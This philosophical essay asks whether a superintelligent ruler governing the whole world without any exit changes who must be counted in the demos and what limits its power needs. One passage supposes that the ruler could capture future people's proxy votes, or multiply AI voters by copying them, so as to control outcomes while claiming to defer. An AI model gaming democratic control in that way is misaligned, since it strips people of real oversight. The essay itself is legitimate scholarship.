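Republican political philosophers, for whom freedom means not being dominated, have a further reason to value exit. An employee who can easily get an equally good job elsewhere has less to fear from her manager's moods, even if she never leaves, as long as her manager knows she could. Robert Taylor, in *Exit Left* (2017), argues that republicans should rely more on this kind of protection, including by making it easier for people to choose between local governments.

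Frank Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) defines domination partly by how much a person would lose by leaving a relationship. On Lovett's account, a person suffers domination to the extent that she depends on a relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over her, and the more she would lose by leaving, the more she depends on it. Power is arbitrary when no effective rules or procedures known to everyone concerned constrain it from outside.

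People's dependence on the superintelligent ruler is as great as it could be, because they cannot leave. Lovett's definition doesn't imply that they are therefore dominated, since effective constraints on the ruler, which don't include its own good intentions, could make its power less arbitrary. But these constraints would have to provide all the protection, whereas a weak labour law might be enough for the employee because she could also resign.

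### Refuge and the need for somewhere to go

People also need to be able to escape when consent and pressure have failed. Abizadeh argues that a tyranny in one country is less terrifying than one over the whole world because outsiders may help to change it from abroad and may meanwhile offer its victims a safe haven. Outsiders can press for change even if their own borders are closed, but to offer a haven they must let the victims in.

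International law protects leaving a country much better than entering another. Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, and to return to their own country. Miller notes that there is no matching general right to immigrate, though people fleeing persecution may apply for asylum, and the Refugee Convention forbids states from sending them back to face it.

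In 1939 the *St. Louis* left Germany for Cuba with more than nine hundred passengers, most of them Jews fleeing the Nazis. Cuba turned the ship away, the United States wouldn't let the passengers land either, and the *St. Louis* returned to Europe. Germany had allowed these people to leave, but they couldn't find a country across the Atlantic that would take them.

East Germans after 1961 had the opposite problem. West Germany regarded them as German citizens and would have admitted them, but their own government had built a wall, and its guards shot people who tried to cross. The East German government could have solved this by itself by letting people leave, whereas the passengers on the *St. Louis* needed another government to admit them.

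The sleeping man in Hume's example is more like the passengers. Hume doesn't say that the ship's master has locked him in or forbidden him to leave. Leaving is pointless because of the sea, which the master didn't put there. If the superintelligent ruler owned all the land on Earth, it could likewise sincerely announce an unlimited right to leave without changing anything.

Philip Pettit argues in *On the People's Terms* (2012) that a state doesn't dominate people merely because they have to live under some state or other, since states cover nearly all the habitable world and no single state decided that they should. Sweden can use this defence if someone complains that she has nowhere stateless to go. A superintelligent ruler would find it harder to use, because its own reach is the reason there is no outside. If it took over the last independent country against that country's wishes, it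 ended exit as deliberately as the East German government did, though it did so by removing the destination instead of stopping people from leaving.

The ruler would be less to blame if every country had joined voluntarily, but that would not help anyone born afterwards. Locke insisted that parents cannot bind their children to a government by any agreement, and that children become free to choose a government when they grow up. Under this ruler, they would have only one government to choose, because earlier generations had given up the alternatives.

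### Rawls's closed society

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls imagined a society that people enter only by birth and leave only by death. He knew that people migrate, but set this aside to work out what citizens owe one another before considering relations between societies. His model is useful here because he thought a society without exit could still have a legitimate government.

Rawls contrasted the state with associations such as churches. If a believer stops accepting her bishop's authority, she can leave the church, and in a free society the state won't punish her. Liberty of conscience therefore makes her acceptance of the bishop's authority voluntary. Rawls denied that a right to emigrate makes acceptance of a government's authority voluntary in the same way. We grow up in a society before we can choose one, and leaving it usually means leaving the language, history and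 culture through which we understand ourselves.

Rawls inferred that a government has to justify its power differently from a church, which can tell a dissatisfied member that she is free to leave. A government should be able to justify its power to citizens who will stay, including those who reject the majority's religion or philosophy. On his principle of legitimacy, citizens exercise political power properly only under a constitution whose essential parts all citizens, as free and equal, could reasonably be expected to endorse.

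Rawls's inference applies even more clearly to the superintelligent ruler, because the closed society he assumed for simplicity would actually exist. But the inference doesn't show that meeting his standard would be sufficient, since the ruler, like Abizadeh's enlightened autocrat, might meet it without consulting anyone.

Rawls's closed society exists alongside others. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which considers relations among peoples, he followed Immanuel Kant in rejecting a world government because he expected it to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife. A superintelligent ruler might be powerful enough to prevent the civil strife, but that wouldn't reassure someone worried about despotism. Rawls also said that societies without equal political rights, which he thought could still be "decent", must allow people to emigrate. So he thought people needed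 emigration as a protection, even though he didn't think it could justify a government's authority.

### Five cases

The table compares what leaving does in five cases. The club is a chess club in a city with several others. The walled state forbids emigration, but other countries still exist. In the fourth case, the superintelligent ruler governs everyone through provinces whose local rules differ. In the fifth, it governs everyone by the same rules.

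| Case | Does staying show consent? | Does leaving create pressure? | Does leaving provide refuge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess club | Usually | Yes, if the club needs members | Yes, its power ends when someone leaves |
| State with free emigration | Rarely, except for informed immigrants | Some, mostly from people it needs | Yes, if another state admits them |
| Walled state | No | No, though outsiders may apply pressure | No, though outsiders may help those inside |
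| One ruler, differing provinces | Sometimes to a province's rules, not to the ruler | On provinces that need people, not on the ruler | From a province, not from the ruler |
| One ruler, uniform rules | No | No | No |

People often defend states as if they were clubs, but the table shows how far states fall short of clubs. A club member who stays has probably chosen to, and one who leaves can go home, whereas an emigrant has to find another state. Even so, free emigration is of some benefit to people in all three columns, though not equally.

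Someone trying to leave is in the same position in the walled state as under the ruler with uniform rules. But only the walled state has neighbours, which, as Bostrom pointed out, may limit how bad it gets. The case of provinces with different rules is harder to judge, because people would have real choices about where to live, perhaps more than most people have now.

### Moving between provinces

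In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argues for this kind of arrangement by imagining that each person can create any world she likes, and that everyone in it can leave for a world of their own. If you created a world in which you took nearly everything, the others would leave. A world is stable only if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. People would be unlikely to exploit one another for long, because anyone who got less out of a world than she added to it could find others who would welcome her on better terms.

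In the real world nobody can create new companions, moving is expensive, and communities can harm their neighbours or hide the alternatives from their children. Nozick's practical version is therefore a framework in which people form many different communities and can leave them. A community may be communist or strictly religious if its members want that. He has a central authority enforce the framework, for instance by stopping one community from conquering another and protecting people who want to leave.

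People can leave any community in Nozick's framework, but they can't leave the framework itself. He identifies it with the minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, and he defends that state with a separate argument that it could arise without violating anyone's rights. The freedom to move helps to justify what communities do to their members, but not the authority that makes the movement possible. The superintelligent ruler would hold that authority, with far more power than Nozick thought any state should have.

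Chandran Kukathas, in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), relies even more heavily on the right to leave. He thinks a free society should tolerate groups that treat their members illiberally, as long as those members may leave. He thinks people can be free to leave even if they would lose a great deal by leaving. Susan Moller Okin objected in a 2002 article that girls in some groups receive little schooling and marry young, so the people with the most reason to leave may be the least able to.

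In an earlier article, *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), Kukathas said that people are really free to leave a group only if there is a wider society open to those who leave. In a world made up entirely of closed tribes, a person would have to conform or go into the wilderness. The superintelligent ruler could meet this condition better than existing states do. It could pay for people's journeys, protect them on the way, teach every child about the other provinces and require each province to admit newcomers.

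Suppose a doctor lives in a province that forbids her to help dying patients end their lives, and she thinks the ban is wrong. If another province permits it, she can learn that province's rules and then choose to move there. She would be rather like Hume's foreigner, and her choice might well count as consent to the new province's rules. But it wouldn't be consent to the ruler, any more than Hume's passenger would consent to the voyage by moving to a better cabin.

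Her move might also put some pressure on the province she left, if it is short of doctors, but not on the ruler, which still governs her and loses nothing. The ruler could learn from how many people moved that the ban was unpopular, but only because the provinces had different rules. If the ruler itself blocked assisted dying everywhere, unhappy doctors would have no reason to move, so the ruler could not learn of their discontent this way.

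Hirschman's warning about exile applies here too. If doctors who oppose the ban keep leaving the province, the patients who remain will have fewer people to argue for them. Easy relocation might also keep people quiet about the ruler's own decisions. Someone who objects to how it treats her province may move instead of organising a protest, and the ruler would seem to have satisfied her. The ruler could make this mistake itself, even if it didn't offer relocation as a trick to silence her.

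Relocation is most useful to people who need refuge from a local tyranny. Abizadeh argues that a variety of political communities gives a person valuable options only if she can actually join them, and the ruler could ensure that she can. But a duty to admit everyone would take away the control over membership that Miller considers part of a community's self-determination, and a small religious province might not survive it. The ruler could limit how many people each province had to take, as long as everyone always had somewhere decent to go.

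None of this would protect someone from the ruler. If the doctor offended her provincial government, she could find safety in the next province, but she would be no safer from the ruler there, because her refuge would depend on the ruler's permission. The provinces could differ only as far as the ruler allowed, and it could change all their rules overnight. Another province would be a real refuge only if the ruler gave up its power to enforce anything there, and then there would be an outside again.

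## Whether the loss of exit changes who must be counted

Suppose a country closes its border and forbids anyone inside to leave. Its permanent residents have the same claim to a vote as before, since the same laws bind them and the same police enforce those laws. They may need the vote more, because they can no longer escape a bad government, but the closure doesn't change which of them should be counted. It can change whether a visitor should be. Few people would have thought that a Portuguese tourist who came for a week should vote in the country's elections, but if the border stays closed for ten years, it is hard to see why she shouldn't.

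Losing exit could change who belongs to the demos, how strong a claim each member has, or what members may demand, such as a veto instead of a single vote. It is easy to confuse stronger claims with claims held by more people. For the permanent residents, only the strength of the claim seems to change, while the tourist seems to gain a claim to membership.

### Why the chance to leave seems irrelevant

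The all-subjected principle includes no condition about leaving, and none of the main accounts of subjection depends on whether people could end it. A Swede with a job offer in Oslo could move next month, but until she does, Swedish tax law binds her exactly as it binds a neighbour who has nowhere else to go.

Actual electorates fit this view. No democracy checks whether its citizens could find a home abroad before it lets them vote, and dual citizens vote alongside everyone else. Members of a chess club can leave easily, yet they vote at its meetings. If being able to leave cancelled a person's claim to a vote, a government could shrink its electorate by sending its opponents visas and plane tickets. An opponent who chose to stay would lose her vote, although the government would have as much power over her as before.

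James comes closest to making membership depend on exit. He reserves the vote for people whose subjection is non-autonomous and indefinite, but the first condition concerns how they *became* subject. A citizen born under a state didn't choose it, so on his view too she keeps her vote, even if she could easily leave now.

This suggests that the loss of exit cannot bring settled people into the demos, because they were already in it. It could still matter for people whom democrats leave out even though they are subject to rule.

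### People who are passing through

In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) says that the citizen body must include everyone subject to the laws of the state except transients and people shown to be unable to care for themselves. He defends the exception for incapacity but not the one for transients, which he had already made in *Democracy and Its Critics*.

The all-subjected principle needs a defence because it seems to give tourists a vote, since they are clearly subject to the laws of the country they visit. Andrić points out that these laws bind tourists, who face sanctions for breaking them. He thinks this gives them some claim to a vote, which other considerations presumably outweigh. He also notes that the all-affected principle has the same difficulty, since the host country's decisions affect its visitors.

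López-Guerra (2005) argued in *Should Expatriates Vote?* that tourists should be left out because they would be "electing decision-makers whose resolutions would not be binding on them later" (quoted in Angell 2019, *A Life Plan Principle of Voting Rights*). If an American on a short holiday in Cancún could vote there, he might help choose a Mexican government that would pass laws for years, but he would live under those laws for only a few days.

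Angell replies that this doesn't explain why Mexico shouldn't let tourists vote *before* they arrive, on the laws that will bind them during their stay. In later work, López-Guerra says instead that a person must be "regularly subject" to a legal system to have a vote, and that a tourist's life is not governed by the system of the country he visits. The political theorist Matt Whitt similarly thinks that a country's laws govern its residents' lives but only its visitors' travels.

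This could mean that the laws govern a tourist's life less, or only that they govern it for less time. Angell rejects both versions. If laws govern a person's life more when they forbid more of what he wants to do, would-be criminals have a stronger claim to vote than people with no urge to break the law. American law might also constrain the lives of many Cubans and Mexicans, which would include people abroad whom supporters of the all-subjected principle usually want to exclude.

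Angell objects to the version based on time by imagining that Mexico discovers electoral irregularities and calls a new election in three weeks, with a referendum on whether recent laws should stay in force until then. An American who is on holiday there for the whole three weeks will be subject to the result for as long as any Mexican, but most people still wouldn't give him a vote. The example is less decisive than it looks, because Mexicans may have to live with what happens in those three weeks long after he has flown home. If we rule out lasting consequences, it is less obvious that he should have no say.

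Whether or not these reasons succeed, they all depend on the Portuguese tourist leaving Mexico. He won't be there later, the laws bind him only briefly, and he lives most of his life under another government. That government probably also gives him a vote, which makes it easier to accept that he can't vote in Mexico. None of this is still true after he has spent ten years behind a closed border.

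Nobody is a transient under a superintelligent ruler with no outside and no exit. A traveller who crosses three provinces in a week has the same ruler in all of them, and its decisions will still bind her when she gets home. Dahl's exception for transients could therefore remain in the ruler's constitution unchanged without excluding anybody.

Angell would reach the same result for most versions of the ruler without relying on duration. Under Angell's life plan principle, a person should have a say if and only if a decision will actually affect the central plans she has chosen for her life, or will stop her from developing or revising such plans. A week's holiday doesn't usually involve such plans, so tourists have no vote. A ruler that determines which jobs and homes exist affects everyone's central plans. But a ruler that only makes murder impossible may affect hardly anyone's, and under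 this principle the loss of exit alone wouldn't give the rest of humanity a say in that decision.

### People who have already left

Expatriates raise the opposite problem, because they are usually citizens but no longer live under their country's laws. López-Guerra argues that letting them keep their votes is incompatible with democratic ideals, because he thinks the citizen body should consist of people who live permanently under its laws. On this view, a Swede who moved to Australia twenty years ago should not vote in Swedish elections.

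Practice has gone the other way. Burton (2026), in a law thesis at the University of Ottawa, reports that voting by non-resident citizens has expanded hugely over the past fifty years. Democratic theorists tend to object that these citizens aren't sufficiently subject to the laws, but constitutional courts have overwhelmingly affirmed their right to vote in national elections. The legal scholar Rubio-Marín argues that emigrants have a right to keep their original nationality, and with it the option to return, but no similar right to vote from abroad.

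Exiles are a hard case for López-Guerra. If a government drives out its critics and then removes them from the electoral roll for living elsewhere, it benefits twice from its own wrongdoing. Ashwini Vasanthakumar argues in Bowman's collection that exiles can legitimately have some influence at home because they often have a stake in how their country fares. Bauböck also bases citizenship on a legitimate stake in a particular community's self-government in *Democratic inclusion* (2018). He thinks subjection supports a claim to equal protection under the law instead.

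López-Guerra and his critics would agree on whom the superintelligent ruler must count. It has no expatriates, since nobody has left its power, and everyone has a stake in how it governs. They would still disagree about people who move between provinces. If the doctor who objects to her province's ban on assisted dying moves to another, her old province must decide whether she can still vote there, and her new one must decide how soon she can.

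Bauböck explains why these questions move to smaller territories. A person who moves from Lyon to Marseille has migrated between cities but not between countries, so cities have a higher proportion of newcomers than their countries do. He observes that if we treat all the land on Earth as one territory, every human society has been static. The ruler's territory covers all that land, so everyone is a permanent resident of it but may still be a newcomer in a province.

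### A thousand adults in two states

Suppose two neighbouring states, North and South, have 1,000 adults between them. Each state has 480 settled adults. Another 30 across the two states are travelling but have a home in one of them to return to. The last 10 have given up their homes in both states and move back and forth for seasonal work, never staying in either long enough to count as residents.

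If both states exclude transients but let travellers vote at home, 990 adults have a vote somewhere and the seasonal workers have none. At any moment, one of the two governments can tax or arrest these workers, yet each government says that they are only passing through. This may be an adequate answer to the 30 travellers, who have a vote elsewhere, but it is a poor answer to the seasonal workers.

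Excluding expatriates as well as tourists can leave more people without a vote. Suppose North removes its citizens from the roll after six months abroad, and South adds newcomers to its roll after two years. Someone who moves from North to South then has no vote for eighteen months. López-Guerra's reasons for the two exclusions may each look sensible, but together the exclusions leave some people without a vote unless the new state adds them to its roll by the time the old one removes them.

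Suppose instead that North and South both close their borders permanently, and everyone must stay where they are. The travellers and seasonal workers are no longer passing through, so all 1,000 adults qualify for a vote. They also all qualify if a single ruler replaces both states.

| Adults | Two open states | Two closed states | One ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 settled | Vote where they live | Vote where they live | Vote on the ruler's decisions |
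| 30 travellers | Vote at home | Vote where they are trapped | Vote on the ruler's decisions |
| 10 seasonal workers | No vote | Vote where they are trapped | Vote on the ruler's decisions |
| **Total with a vote** | **990** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

The closed states show that losing exit can be enough to bring the seasonal workers into a demos, even when there is still an outside. Someone who thinks exit is irrelevant to membership can reply that the workers were always subject to somebody's laws, and so always had a claim. This reply is correct about the principle, because losing exit doesn't subject anyone who was previously free of all government. But losing exit does remove the two states' excuse for leaving the workers out.

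Replacing the states with one ruler also changes how much a vote counts for the other 990, though not whether they have one. A settled adult in North used to share her government with about 500 people and now shares it with 1,000, so her vote counts for about half as much. Her vote lost weight because everybody now has the same ruler, not because she can no longer leave.

### When the principle excludes nobody

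If everyone is subject to a power, the all-subjected principle includes everyone in the demos. Suppose we add a condition, C, so that a person belongs to the demos if and only if she is subject *and* meets C. When everyone is subject, C alone determines who belongs.

In a world of states, almost everyone is excluded from any particular demos because they aren't subject to its rule. Sweden can explain why eight billion people have no vote in its elections by saying that they live elsewhere, without a theory of mental capacity. The ruler can't say this about anyone, so every exclusion has to rest on what a person is able to do or on what kind of being can have a claim at all.

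Robert Goodin, in Bowman's collection, lists the people inside a state's borders who usually can't vote: children, visiting foreigners, and foreigners who live there permanently. Citizens living abroad usually can vote. Under a ruler with no outside, there would be no foreigners, so only children would remain on the list. Dietrich argues that states organised by territory, unlike religious communities, owe their permanent residents voting rights, and under this ruler everyone would be a permanent resident.

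Even this demos would have a boundary. Bauböck points out that a single polity of all human beings would still exclude other animals, which it could in principle include. In a paper in the same collection by Bowman, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg address where such lines belong. They argue that being affected by or subjected to a decision is not enough for membership, which also requires certain standards of *patiency* and *agency*. A political patient has interests that matter politically for its own sake. A political agent can form judgements about decisions and act on them. A river has no interests of its own that it could care about and cannot form judgements, even though it may have legal rights in some countries.

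Dahl's exception for people who cannot care for themselves makes agency a condition of being counted. The condition isn't comparative, so a person who can look after her own interests still meets it when her ruler is far more capable than she is. The exception could become dangerous under such a ruler if capacity meant competence compared with the best available decision-maker, because every adult would then be in the position of a small child.

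Dahl rejected government by the most competent, which he called guardianship. He thought that power corrupts guardians and that no group of adults is so much better qualified than the rest that it should have final authority. The first objection is weaker here because the ruler is assumed to have good intentions, and the second because the ruler has superior abilities. His better argument for this case is that governing involves choosing between good ends that conflict, such as economic equality and economic incentives. Knowing more about the consequences doesn't by itself determine how much of one to give up for the other. For the same reason, he thought a patient could rely on her doctor's diagnosis and still decide for herself whether to have the treatment.

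He also requires an independent finding, through some kind of judicial process, before a state treats an adult as incapable. Independence is harder to secure when the ruler has power over every court. A woman whom a court in one country wrongly declares incompetent might live a normal life in another, but under the ruler the mistaken finding would apply wherever she went. Losing exit is therefore a reason to demand stronger proof of incapacity, although it doesn't show that any particular person has been misjudged.

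### Children

Angell describes a four-year-old, Louise, who wants to drive a car and earn money to buy one. The law forbids both, so she is subject to a law she disapproves of. Angell quotes an earlier book in which Beckman accepted that, on the all-subjected principle, a child's right to vote follows "for exactly the same reason" as an adult's.

Whitt suggests that children are subject to the law differently because they have different legal obligations. Angell considers three versions of this idea. The first is that children only have duties to refrain from things, such as shoplifting, while adults must also do things, such as pay tax. But then unemployed people who pay no income tax would have a weaker claim to vote. The second is that children have fewer duties overall, but so do some severely disabled adults. The third is that young children differ because the state can't prosecute them.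 But laws do much more than create crimes, and the laws that give children rights apply to them fully.

López-Guerra instead excludes very young children because they can't understand what an election is about. Angell thinks this exclusion is an ad hoc addition to a principle based on subjection. The exclusion looks less ad hoc if agency is a condition of membership for everyone. But a consistent test of agency might admit many fifteen-year-olds, so it doesn't obviously support current voting ages.

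Even though Louise fails the test of agency, adults making decisions have to consider what happens to her, because she is a political patient. Angell excludes children because they don't yet have life plans of their own. Using that test to decide whose interests matter, and not only who should vote, would leave small children with no political claim at all, which is much harder to accept.

Louise is four and already goes where her parents take her, so she loses little now under the ruler, but she loses the option to leave when she grows up. A state can tell its children that as adults they will be able to vote, and to leave if they dislike what they inherit. Suppose that today's adults ask the ruler to assign everyone a career and make the arrangement permanent. In a world of states, Louise could have moved at eighteen to a country that hadn't done this. Under the ruler, she would reach adulthood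 unable to vote on a rule this important to her life or to escape it by leaving.

The loss of exit strengthens Louise's claim to protection. That is a reason to represent children now, or to prevent adults from making such decisions permanent. But it doesn't give her the capacity to vote, because a four-year-old still doesn't understand elections.

### People who do not exist yet

The position of future people changes more. On Goodin and Arrhenius's conditional version of the all-subjected principle, the people who *would be* subject to a law could include some who aren't born yet. In an ordinary state, these people are hard to identify. Some of the children born in Sweden in 2090 will leave, and immigrants will arrive from countries that may not exist today. This difficulty disappears under the superintelligent ruler, because everyone born on Earth while it rules will be subject to it from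 birth until death.

Future people will also have interests, so they will be patients once they exist, but they aren't agents now. Arrhenius, in another paper in Bowman's collection, suggests giving them "guardian angels", representatives who would vote in their interests. He finds that on some versions of the all-affected principle this leads to total utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total well-being.

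Suppose that 80 billion people will live under the ruler over the next thousand years, and that each has one vote today, cast by a proxy. These votes would outnumber those of the 8 billion living people by ten to one and could decide every issue. If the ruler were chosen to cast them because it could predict future people's interests better than anyone else, it would control ten of every eleven votes while sincerely claiming to defer to humanity. It could also gain votes by encouraging people to have more children.

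One could instead treat future people as moral patients without votes and ask the living to consider their interests. Dahl gives a reason to doubt that this would protect them. He argues that people excluded from government have rarely had their interests adequately protected, and recalls that John Stuart Mill asked in 1861 whether Parliament ever looked at a question with the eyes of a working man. British workers could at least organise and demand the vote, but future people can't, so their protection would have to come from something other than their own political pressure.

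Dahl's argument doesn't show how many votes the representatives of future people should have. A small number of representatives could make sure the living hear about long-term harms without deciding every question themselves. But this would give up the idea that every future person counts equally as a voter, and someone would have to defend the number chosen.

Other AI systems might also have a claim to be counted. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg conclude that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle excludes them simply for being AI systems, but they think it uncertain whether any will ever meet the standards of agency and patiency. If some did, the ruler could create a majority by running millions of copies of them. A rule admitting AI systems would therefore need limits on who may create new voters, as well as a test of who qualifies.

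### Stronger claims for the same people

A rival view holds that the loss of exit matters a great deal but has little to do with membership. People who can't leave depend entirely on their say in decisions, so they may demand a stronger say than people who can leave. On this view, the right response to a closed border is to let residents block more decisions, not to enfranchise more people.

Bauböck's account of boundaries gives it some support. He agrees with Hirschman that easy exit may weaken voice, but thinks that having no possibility of exit "fatally undermines the effectiveness of voice". He compares a polity without boundaries to a spontaneous crowd, which has no procedure for counting votes and nobody to address. He goes further than the rival view by rejecting the idea of a self-governing global demos altogether.

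The comparison with a crowd doesn't fit the superintelligent ruler very well, because people would know whom to address and the ruler could count their votes. Bauböck's worry about effectiveness is more serious, because a voter who can neither leave nor remove the ruler has little to bargain with. If he is right, putting everyone on the electoral roll may not give them self-government.

It is less clear how people's claims should become stronger. The simplest approach, giving a heavier vote to people who can't leave, changes no result when nobody can leave, because everyone's vote grows equally. The *loss* of exit is also a poor basis for unequal weights. A billionaire who could have lived in any of fifty countries loses far more options than a peasant who could never afford to leave her village, and it would be perverse to give him extra votes as compensation for becoming more like her.

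Weighting votes by how long people will be subject raises another problem. The political theorist David Owen proposed giving transients a smaller vote, based on the scope, degree and duration of their subjection. Angell objects that women's votes would then tend to be heavier than men's, because women live longer. Under the ruler, subjection ends only at death, so duration would mean remaining life. A woman with sixty years to live would have six times the vote of a man with ten. Axel Gosseries, in Bowman's collection, concludes that arguments for giving older people's votes less weight face serious and perhaps insurmountable objections.

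Changing the decision rule avoids this, since it can strengthen everyone's position without ranking people. Suppose the 1,000 adults from the earlier example now live under one ruler, with 500 in the province of North and 500 in South. The ruler asks them to vote on a new restriction. North votes 330 to 170 in favour, and South votes 290 to 210 against. The same 1,000 people count under every rule, but the restriction passes by 540 to 460 under simple majority rule and fails under both a two-thirds rule, which requires 667 votes, and a rule that requires a majority in each province.

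Bauböck recommends separate majorities in each country for decisions whose effects cross a border, such as whether to open a nuclear power station nearby. He argues that if two countries pooled their votes, the larger one would decide. Requiring both majorities gives each country a veto without merging them into one demos, because each still governs itself. People can therefore gain power over a decision without joining the demos that proposed it. Under the ruler, provinces could have such vetoes even though everyone in them already belonged to the ruler's demos.

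A veto isn't a straightforward substitute for exit, however, because it also gives a person control over which rules apply to other people. When the doctor leaves a province that bans assisted dying, she escapes the ban, but it stays in place for those who want it. If she could veto the ban, she would end it for everyone. If all 1,000 adults had a veto, almost nothing could pass. The rival view therefore needs a rule for which groups may block which decisions, and that rule will matter especially to minorities who would otherwise lose every vote.

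Requiring higher majorities can also make the loss of exit worse. Suppose the restriction is already in force and people are voting on whether to repeal it. If 540 vote to repeal it and 460 vote to keep it, a two-thirds rule leaves it in place. In a world of states, some of the 540 could have moved somewhere without the restriction, but under the ruler they have to stay and obey it. Anyone who wants higher majorities because people can't leave should therefore require them for new restrictions and let a simple majority repeal old ones.

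## Limiting the ruler's reach instead of enlarging the demos

A two-thirds rule would block some new restrictions, but the ruler could still impose anything that two thirds of the voters supported, anywhere on Earth. Some people would object to that power under any voting rule. The all-subjected principle doesn't help them much, because it specifies only who should share control of whatever power a government has. Equal votes in the enlarged state likewise didn't give Dietrich's colonised people their independence.

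Bauböck makes a similar point about inclusion in general. He sees no use in arguing about who has a right to join a demos while taking its historical boundaries for granted, so a theory of inclusion also needs a theory of legitimate boundaries.

### Three ways to repair a mismatch

Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, considers what a body has power over as well as who votes in it. He thinks most writers have concentrated on a body's constituency (who takes part) and taken for granted its domain (where and to whom its decisions apply) and its scope (which issues it may decide). Ideally, the three fit together, so that people decide matters that are properly theirs, for an area that only they inhabit. If they don't, changing any one of them may solve the problem.

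Suppose a town council bans fishing in a lake that the town shares with a village, and the villagers have no vote on the council. The council could change its constituency by giving them votes, its domain by limiting the ban to the town's side of the lake, or its scope by handing control of fishing to a body that the town and the village run together.

The American terrorism statute applies to the shopkeeper in Jakarta, who has no vote on it. Giving the shopkeeper a vote would remove this mismatch by changing the constituency. Miller instead advises states to stop making most such laws, which would change the domain.

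Miller also doubts that a vote always helps the person who gets it. A newly included minority may lose every time, and the majority may harden its position in response. In the version of the paper in Bowman's collection, he argues that a typical member can expect to win more often than not over a long series of decisions on different subjects. A group that faces the same majority every time cannot expect this, and he sees a democratic argument for redrawing the boundary in such cases.

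Under the superintelligent ruler, the constituency can hardly get any larger. Suppose 400 million people share a religion, and the rest of humanity keeps voting to make their holy day a working day. The believers already have votes, so including them in the demos can't help. They need the ruler to stop deciding about holidays, or at least to stop deciding for them.

For some decisions, a worldwide constituency would be much too large. Miller mentions that Oxford City Council may decide about rubbish collection but not about health services. If the ruler put Oxford's rubbish collection to a worldwide vote, the rest of humanity would outnumber the city's roughly 160,000 residents by about fifty thousand to one, so the residents would have no real control over the service even though each of them had a vote.

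In most cases it makes more sense to limit which matters the ruler may decide than to exempt places from its rule. People in every region have reason to want their schools and holidays left alone, so there is no reason to exempt only some regions. On a few matters, exempting a region could be disastrous. If the ruler exists partly to stop anyone from releasing an engineered virus, it can't exempt one valley, because a virus released there would spread everywhere else. Miller similarly allows states to apply their laws abroad when self-defence requires it. This suggests a ruler with authority over the whole world, but only on very few matters.

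However, Miller's scheme concerns what a body is entitled to decide. Courts and the national government would stop Oxford's councillors if they tried to take over the city's hospitals. Nobody could stop the superintelligent ruler from going beyond its agenda, so shortening that agenda would restrict what it is entitled to do without reducing its power.

### World government with a short agenda

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant thought that if one power absorbed all other states, its laws would lose their force as its territory grew, and it would become a soulless despotism that eventually collapsed into anarchy. He preferred a federation of independent states, although he thought states without a common ruler always live under the threat of war.

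Part of Kant's prediction is about the difficulty of governing at a distance. An eighteenth-century empire had to rely on distant officials and slow letters, whereas a superintelligent ruler could enforce its rules equally well everywhere. But this makes Kant's warning more serious, because the despotism he feared would eventually have fallen apart, while one that didn't weaken with distance might last indefinitely.

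Rawls accepted Kant's warning but applied it to a world government with the legal powers that central governments normally have. He expected peoples to set up common organisations with narrower tasks, including one to keep trade fair and one resembling the United Nations. So his objection may not apply to a global authority with only a few powers.

Goodin proposes a global authority of this kind in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Empowering Affected Interests* (2024). He argues that it once made sense for people to vote with their neighbours, because they dealt with neighbours more often, more deeply and on more subjects than with strangers. People now strongly affect others far away, so he thinks neighbourhood is no longer a good guide to who should decide together. He would add a higher tier of government in which everyone a state affects or subjects beyond its borders has a vote. Local and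 national governments would remain, and some private matters would be beyond the reach of every tier.

In the same volume, Warren gives a reason for wanting such a tier. Some of the forces that shape people's lives, such as climate change, have no single body responsible for them, and he thinks people should create one in those cases. He counts the Paris climate agreement as a step in that direction. Someone who wants to reduce the ruler's agenda to nothing would have to explain who should deal with these problems instead.

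Goodin states his rule for dividing work between the tiers in two ways, and the difference matters if the top tier is superintelligent. In one place he says that decisions should be local if they can "most effectively and efficiently" be made locally. Elsewhere he says only that local governments should handle whatever they can handle efficiently and effectively. Between human governments, the two versions often give similar results. But a superintelligent ruler might run every school and fire brigade better than any town could, so the first version would give it nearly everything. Under the second, a town keeps its fire brigade as long as the brigade does its job well enough. Someone still has to judge what counts as well enough, and that shouldn't be the ruler.

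A short agenda also weakens the case for equal votes. Goodin justifies giving everyone one vote because a legislature decides many things. Some people have more at stake in farming and others in transport, so their stakes may roughly balance out. This argument doesn't apply to a body with one job, such as a water board, where he thinks votes might have to reflect what each person has at stake. He therefore wants the new tier to control a wide range of matters.

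A ruler that decided only about cooling the planet and mining the deep sea would be much like a water board. People on some coasts might have a great deal at stake in both, and people far inland very little in either. Goodin's argument would no longer support equal votes, and the three billion people who stood to lose most from the cooling scheme would have a better case for their votes counting more. Giving the ruler more subjects to decide could even out the stakes, but it would be perverse to let it run everyone's schools just to make the voting fairer. It seems better to keep the agenda short and accept that the ruler may have to weight the votes or give special protection to those with most at stake.

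Goodin's tiers partly answer Rawls's objection, because the top tier wouldn't have the powers of an ordinary central government, but they don't resolve Kant's worry about despotism. In existing federations, the lower governments usually have their own officials and police, and can refuse to cooperate when the centre oversteps its powers. A province under the superintelligent ruler could formally have the same constitution, but its refusal to cooperate would make no difference.

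### An island of fifty people

The ruler could try to restore an outside instead of shortening its agenda. Suppose 50 people live on the island from the earlier example, which the ruler promised to leave alone. The ruler enforces nothing there, but it guards the surrounding water so that nobody enters or leaves without its permission, and it keeps the power to return.

India has a similar policy towards North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal. It claims the island, forbids outsiders from approaching and patrols the waters, but leaves the few dozen or few hundred inhabitants to themselves. When islanders killed an American missionary who had landed there in 2018, police arrested people who had helped him get there but left the islanders alone.

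On the enforcement account, the 50 people aren't subject to the ruler in anything they do on the island, because no institution would stop or punish them. They are subject to its rule about the perimeter, as is everyone else on Earth, because its guards would turn back anyone's boat. If Bentham was right that a sovereign's subjects are those it can physically hurt, the islanders are subjects in every respect.

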